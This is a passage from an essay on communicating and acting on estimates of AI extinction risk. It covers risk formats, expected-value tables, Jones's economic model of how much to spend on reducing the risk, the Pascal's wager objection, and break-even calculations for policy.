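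Even the control group's accuracy may be an accident of the survey. People answered on a slider that ran from $0 to $125, and the fair premium was exactly at the midpoint, where someone with no idea what to pay might have left it. The losses were also imaginary, and Bradt measured the effects only once. Evidence that training has lasting benefits is thin elsewhere too. *High Stakes Decision Making* reported in 2001 that statistical training improves reasoning in the short run, but that the evidence on whether the improvement lasts or carries over to other problems was mostly anecdotal.

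*Communication of Statistics and Evidence in Times of Crisis* (Schneider, Kerr and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes communication that aims to persuade from communication that aims to inform. Changed behaviour is a sign of success only when the aim is to persuade; informing succeeds if people understand the risk well enough to weigh it, whatever they then decide. By that standard, a presentation of AI risk should leave someone who sees an estimate of 0.01% less worried than someone who sees 1%, and it has failed if it makes both of them more worried.

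The way an estimate is written also affects how large it seems. Schneider and colleagues advise against comparing risks in the form "1 in X", because readers may be misled by the larger X and think that 1 in 700 is more likely than 1 in 500. A common denominator avoids this. Chances of one in a million, 0.1% and 2% become 1, 1,000 and 20,000 in a million, which makes the differences obvious. But people tend to find 10 in 200 more worrying than 1 in 20, so "20,000 in a million" may alarm them more than "2%" does. Giving the estimate in both forms reduces the influence of either.

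Warnings about AI often describe several routes to disaster, but reading about each route can make people think disaster is less likely. Ingendahl and colleagues found that helping people understand the separate probabilities reduced this tendency. A forecaster who gives 0.5% to an engineered virus, 0.5% to a war and 1% to a loss of control should therefore also state the total, which is 2% if the routes don't overlap.

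### What cutting the risk by a tenth is worth

Suppose a policy would cut the risk that AI kills everyone by a tenth. For the 340 million people in the United States, with each life valued at $10 million, the expected benefit is

risk × 0.1 × 340 million × $10 million.

The table shows this benefit at several levels of risk and whether it justifies three possible costs.

| Estimated risk | Expected benefit | Policy costing $100 million | Policy costing $100 billion | Policy costing $10 trillion |
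|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rounded to zero | $0 | Reject | Reject | Reject |
| 1 in 1 million | $340 million | Accept | Reject | Reject |
| 0.1% | $340 billion | Accept | Accept | Reject |
| 10% | $34 trillion | Accept | Accept | Accept |

Valuing each life at $13 million instead would raise every benefit by 30% and change none of the decisions.

If the true risk is 0.1%, a government that rounds it to zero turns down the $100 billion policy and gives up a net benefit of $240 billion. A government that rounds it up to 10% accepts the $10 trillion policy and loses more than $9.6 trillion. Rounding up does no harm for the two cheaper policies, because they are worthwhile even at 0.1%. How precise an estimate has to be depends on the cost of the policy.

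The figures at the top of the range are not believable as prices. A reduction from 10% to 9% would be worth $100,000 per person, more than the roughly $85,000 that the American economy produces per person in a year. A value of $10 million per life describes how people trade money for small changes in risk, such as paying $100 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death. It doesn't mean that they have $10 million or could pay a thousand times as much to avoid a risk a thousand times as large. As the payments grow, people have to give up things that matter more to them. The $34 trillion figure is evidence that the policy would be worth a great sacrifice, but it doesn't establish how large that sacrifice should be.

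The calculation also leaves out everyone outside the United States and everyone not yet born, so it understates the benefit. But it overstates the benefit if the risk lies decades ahead, because many of the people it counts will have died of something else by then.

### Jones's model

In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), the economist Charles Jones handles large payments by letting each dollar matter more as people give up more. He starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when Americans in effect gave up about 4% of GDP in response to a mortality risk of about 0.3%. Many experts think the risk from AI is at least that large. Jones acknowledges that there is little reason to think 4% was the right amount, so the comparison is only suggestive.

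In the model, people divide their income between consumption and reducing a single risk of extinction, which arrives at the end of a fixed period. The main version assumes that:

- the risk is 1% if nobody spends anything, and it arrives in ten years
- no amount of spending can remove half of it
- spending one whole year's GDP would remove half of the rest
- a life is worth $10 million, or about 180 years of average consumption
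- the coefficient of relative risk aversion is 2, and future generations count for nothing.

If people spend S years' worth of GDP in total, the remaining risk is therefore

0.5% + 0.5% × (½)^S.

Jones finds that the best policy is to spend 15.8% of GDP every year for ten years. At a risk of 0.5%, the figure is 8.3%. If future generations count for twice as much as the remaining lives of people now alive, the 15.8% rises to 29.5%.

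Because nobody knows the right assumptions, the January 2025 draft also reports 10 million simulations with values drawn at random, including risks between 0% and 2%. The best share of GDP to spend on reducing the risk averaged 8.1%. It was at least 1% in about 65% of the simulations and zero in 33%. Spending nothing was best when the risk was very low or spending did little to reduce it. In the main version, for example, a risk of 0.1% would justify no spending.

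The draft's main result is hard to reconcile with its assumptions. Spending 15.8% of GDP for ten years adds up to 1.58 years of GDP and lowers the risk from 1% to about 0.67%. Jones reduces the value of a life to about $6.8 million because the deaths would come ten years from now, when people have fewer years left. Avoiding a third of a percentage point of risk is worth about $23,000 per person at that value, but the spending would cost about $88,000 per person at the draft's figure of $56,000 for a year's consumption.

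The mismatch seems to arise because the draft measures the value of life in years of consumption but counts the sacrifice as though it lasted one year instead of ten. If the sacrifice is counted in all ten years, the same equation gives a recommended spending level of 15.8% of GDP for a 10% risk, 8.3% for a 5% risk, and nothing for any risk below about 2.4%. The weight on future generations then makes a large difference. With the draft's allowance for them, a 1% risk would justify spending about 2.7% of GDP a year instead of nothing.

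Jones's simpler calculation doesn't have this problem. If removing a 1% risk is worth $100,000 per person, and people have 20 years to do it, they should each be willing to pay $5,000 a year, or about 6% of GDP. But this is the most they should pay to remove the whole risk, so it would be too much for a programme that removes only part of it. The published chapter, *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025), concludes that 5% "could be justified", depending on how effective the spending is.

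The assumed effectiveness of spending is the weakest part of any such model. Experts have at least been surveyed on the size of the risk, but no data support the assumption that spending a year's GDP would remove half of the removable risk. Real programmes could do far better if a cheap technical fix exists, or far worse if there are too few useful things to fund. Some precautions, such as a limit on what companies may build, also require little government spending but could deprive everyone else of large benefits.

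### Is this Pascal's wager?

Some critics regard concern about AI as a version of Pascal's wager. In the *Pensées* (1670), Blaise Pascal argued that people should believe in God because any chance of an infinite reward, however small, outweighs any finite loss. Philosophy Now's *Pascal's Artificial Intelligence Wager* explains this reasoning. *AI risk is not a Pascal's wager* points to a familiar flaw: many religions promise eternal bliss to believers and eternal punishment to everyone else. An argument that accepts tiny probabilities can therefore support incompatible actions.

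The comparison with Pascal's Mugging is fair if someone puts the risk at one in a billion and still demands large sacrifices. Cutting that risk by a tenth would prevent 0.034 expected deaths in the United States, worth $340,000 at $10 million per death. To justify spending billions, they would have to count an enormous number of future people as well, and their case would then depend entirely on the size of the stake, as it does in Pascal's Mugging. Those people may never exist, and a higher risk of extinction from other causes makes their existence less likely.

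If the chance of AI catastrophe is 2%, the argument for reducing it doesn't depend on counting future generations. Cutting the risk by a tenth would prevent 680,000 expected deaths among Americans alone. People routinely insure their homes against fires that have a 0.1% chance of happening each year, and this isn't considered a Pascal's wager. A critic can reasonably reply that 2% is far too high, but that is a disagreement about the evidence, not a flaw in the reasoning.

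People again face a very small probability when they ask what their own work would achieve. The mathematician Timothy Gowers discusses such a case in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?* (2026), an essay about Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then left mathematical research for AI safety. Gowers reasons that if mathematicians could reduce the probability of extinction by 0.1%, the expected number of lives saved would be more than eight million.

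This figure is based on reading 0.1% as a tenth of a percentage point, such as a fall from 2% to 1.9%. If mathematicians instead removed 0.1% of a 2% risk, they would save about 160,000 lives in expectation. Either would be a large achievement, but the two readings differ by a factor of 50, so anyone who uses such a number should say which they mean.

If 1,000 mathematicians together lowered the probability of AI catastrophe by 0.1 percentage points, and each contributed equally, each would lower it by one in a million. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* argues that effects this small are normal in safety work. A building may collapse only about once in a million years of use, because many people take care over design, construction and maintenance. A pilot who skips a training session will probably never meet the emergency it covered, but most people still admire pilots who attend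 and don't think these pilots are misled by fear of a tiny probability.

The comparison works best for a group that is known to reduce risk. Aviation has long records showing that training and inspection save lives, but AI safety has no similar evidence about preventing extinction. A new project might also do harm, such as by giving people false confidence or helping companies build more powerful systems sooner. Suppose a project has a 51% chance of lowering the risk by one in a million and a 49% chance of raising it by the same amount. The expected reduction is one in 50 million. That would still save about 160 expected lives worldwide, but a slight change in the odds would make the project harmful on average. Doubt about whether a project helps or harms is a better objection to some AI safety work than the small size of any one person's effect.

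Gowers joined the advisory panel of Tsimerman's new institute because he didn't know how worried to be, and he wants more people to think about the question. He doesn't treat the eight million as proof that they should be worried. He admits that he had avoided the subject, partly because he feared finding that he had moral responsibilities he would rather not have. Someone can therefore treat a risk as zero because they don't want the responsibilities that would come with a larger figure, and presenting the odds more clearly won't help if they never look at them.

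### From a range to a decision

A single figure such as 2% implies more knowledge than anyone has. A range stated in powers of ten, such as 0.1% to 10%, shows the uncertainty better and keeps the difference between 0.1% and 0.01% visible, though a range can become so wide that it rules nothing out. The average is the figure to use in a decision, so someone who thinks 0.1%, 1% and 10% equally plausible should use 3.7%. That average depends mostly on the highest figure, which therefore needs the most scrutiny.

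The range needs to specify an event and a deadline. The calculation for the United States assumed that everyone would die, while the usual survey question is about the death of more than a tenth of humanity. If a tenth of humanity died, spread evenly across countries, the same policy would have a tenth of the benefit. But a precise definition excludes similar outcomes that people also want to avoid, such as a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

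With a range in hand, a decision-maker can ask how high the risk must be for a policy to pay for itself. The break-even risk is

cost ÷ (share of the risk removed × total loss).

A $10 billion policy that cuts the risk of catastrophe by a tenth breaks even if that risk is about 1 in 34,000, assuming a total loss of $3,400 trillion. Someone who puts the risk at 0.01% and someone who puts it at 10% should both support the policy, without needing to agree on the estimate. If the policy would remove only a thousandth of the risk, the break-even point rises to about 0.3%, and their disagreement matters because only the second person should support it. This method is only as reliable as the estimate of how much the policy reduces the risk, which may be even less certain than the risk itself.

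Precautions also have downsides and risks, which belong in the same calculation. Zeckhauser and Sunstein give the example of children who miss Halloween because their parents fear razor blades in the sweets, which are extremely rare. With AI, precautions could lead to deaths. Suppose a one-year delay would cut the risk of extinction by a tenth, but would also postpone medical advances that would save 150,000 Americans a year. At a risk of 0.1%, the delay prevents 34,000 expected American deaths but allows 150,000 others. At 2%, it prevents 680,000. The delay saves lives on balance only if the risk is above about 0.44%.

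In slides, Jones (2025) asks how large a risk of killing everyone people should accept in exchange for AI that raises economic growth to 10% a year. Someone with Bernoulli's logarithmic utility would accept a risk of 33%. Someone with a coefficient of relative risk aversion of 2 or 3 would accept 2% or less, because extra consumption adds little to an already comfortable life. But if AI would also halve death rates, even a person with a coefficient of 3 would accept about 25%. The answer depends at least as much on what people expect to gain from AI as on their attitude to risk. The medical benefits are forecasts too and need the same scepticism as forecasts of catastrophe. Jones also presents the choice as all or nothing, although a delay might keep most of the benefits and remove some of the danger.

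Some measures are worthwhile at any risk in the range. Suppose a $5 billion programme to detect new epidemics would be worth $6 billion against natural diseases alone. It would pay for itself even if AI posed no danger, and any protection against viruses designed with AI's help would be an added benefit. Such a programme can be worth funding without removing the danger completely, although zero-risk bias may make a partial reduction look unattractive.

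A government that adopted only measures of this kind would still be betting that the risk is low. In the example with three policies, only the $100 million one is worthwhile at every risk from one in a million to 10%. If the risk is 10%, stopping there would forgo benefits worth trillions of dollars. Waiting for better evidence can make sense when a cheap measure is available now and the expensive one will still be possible later, but that depends on whether any warning would come in time.
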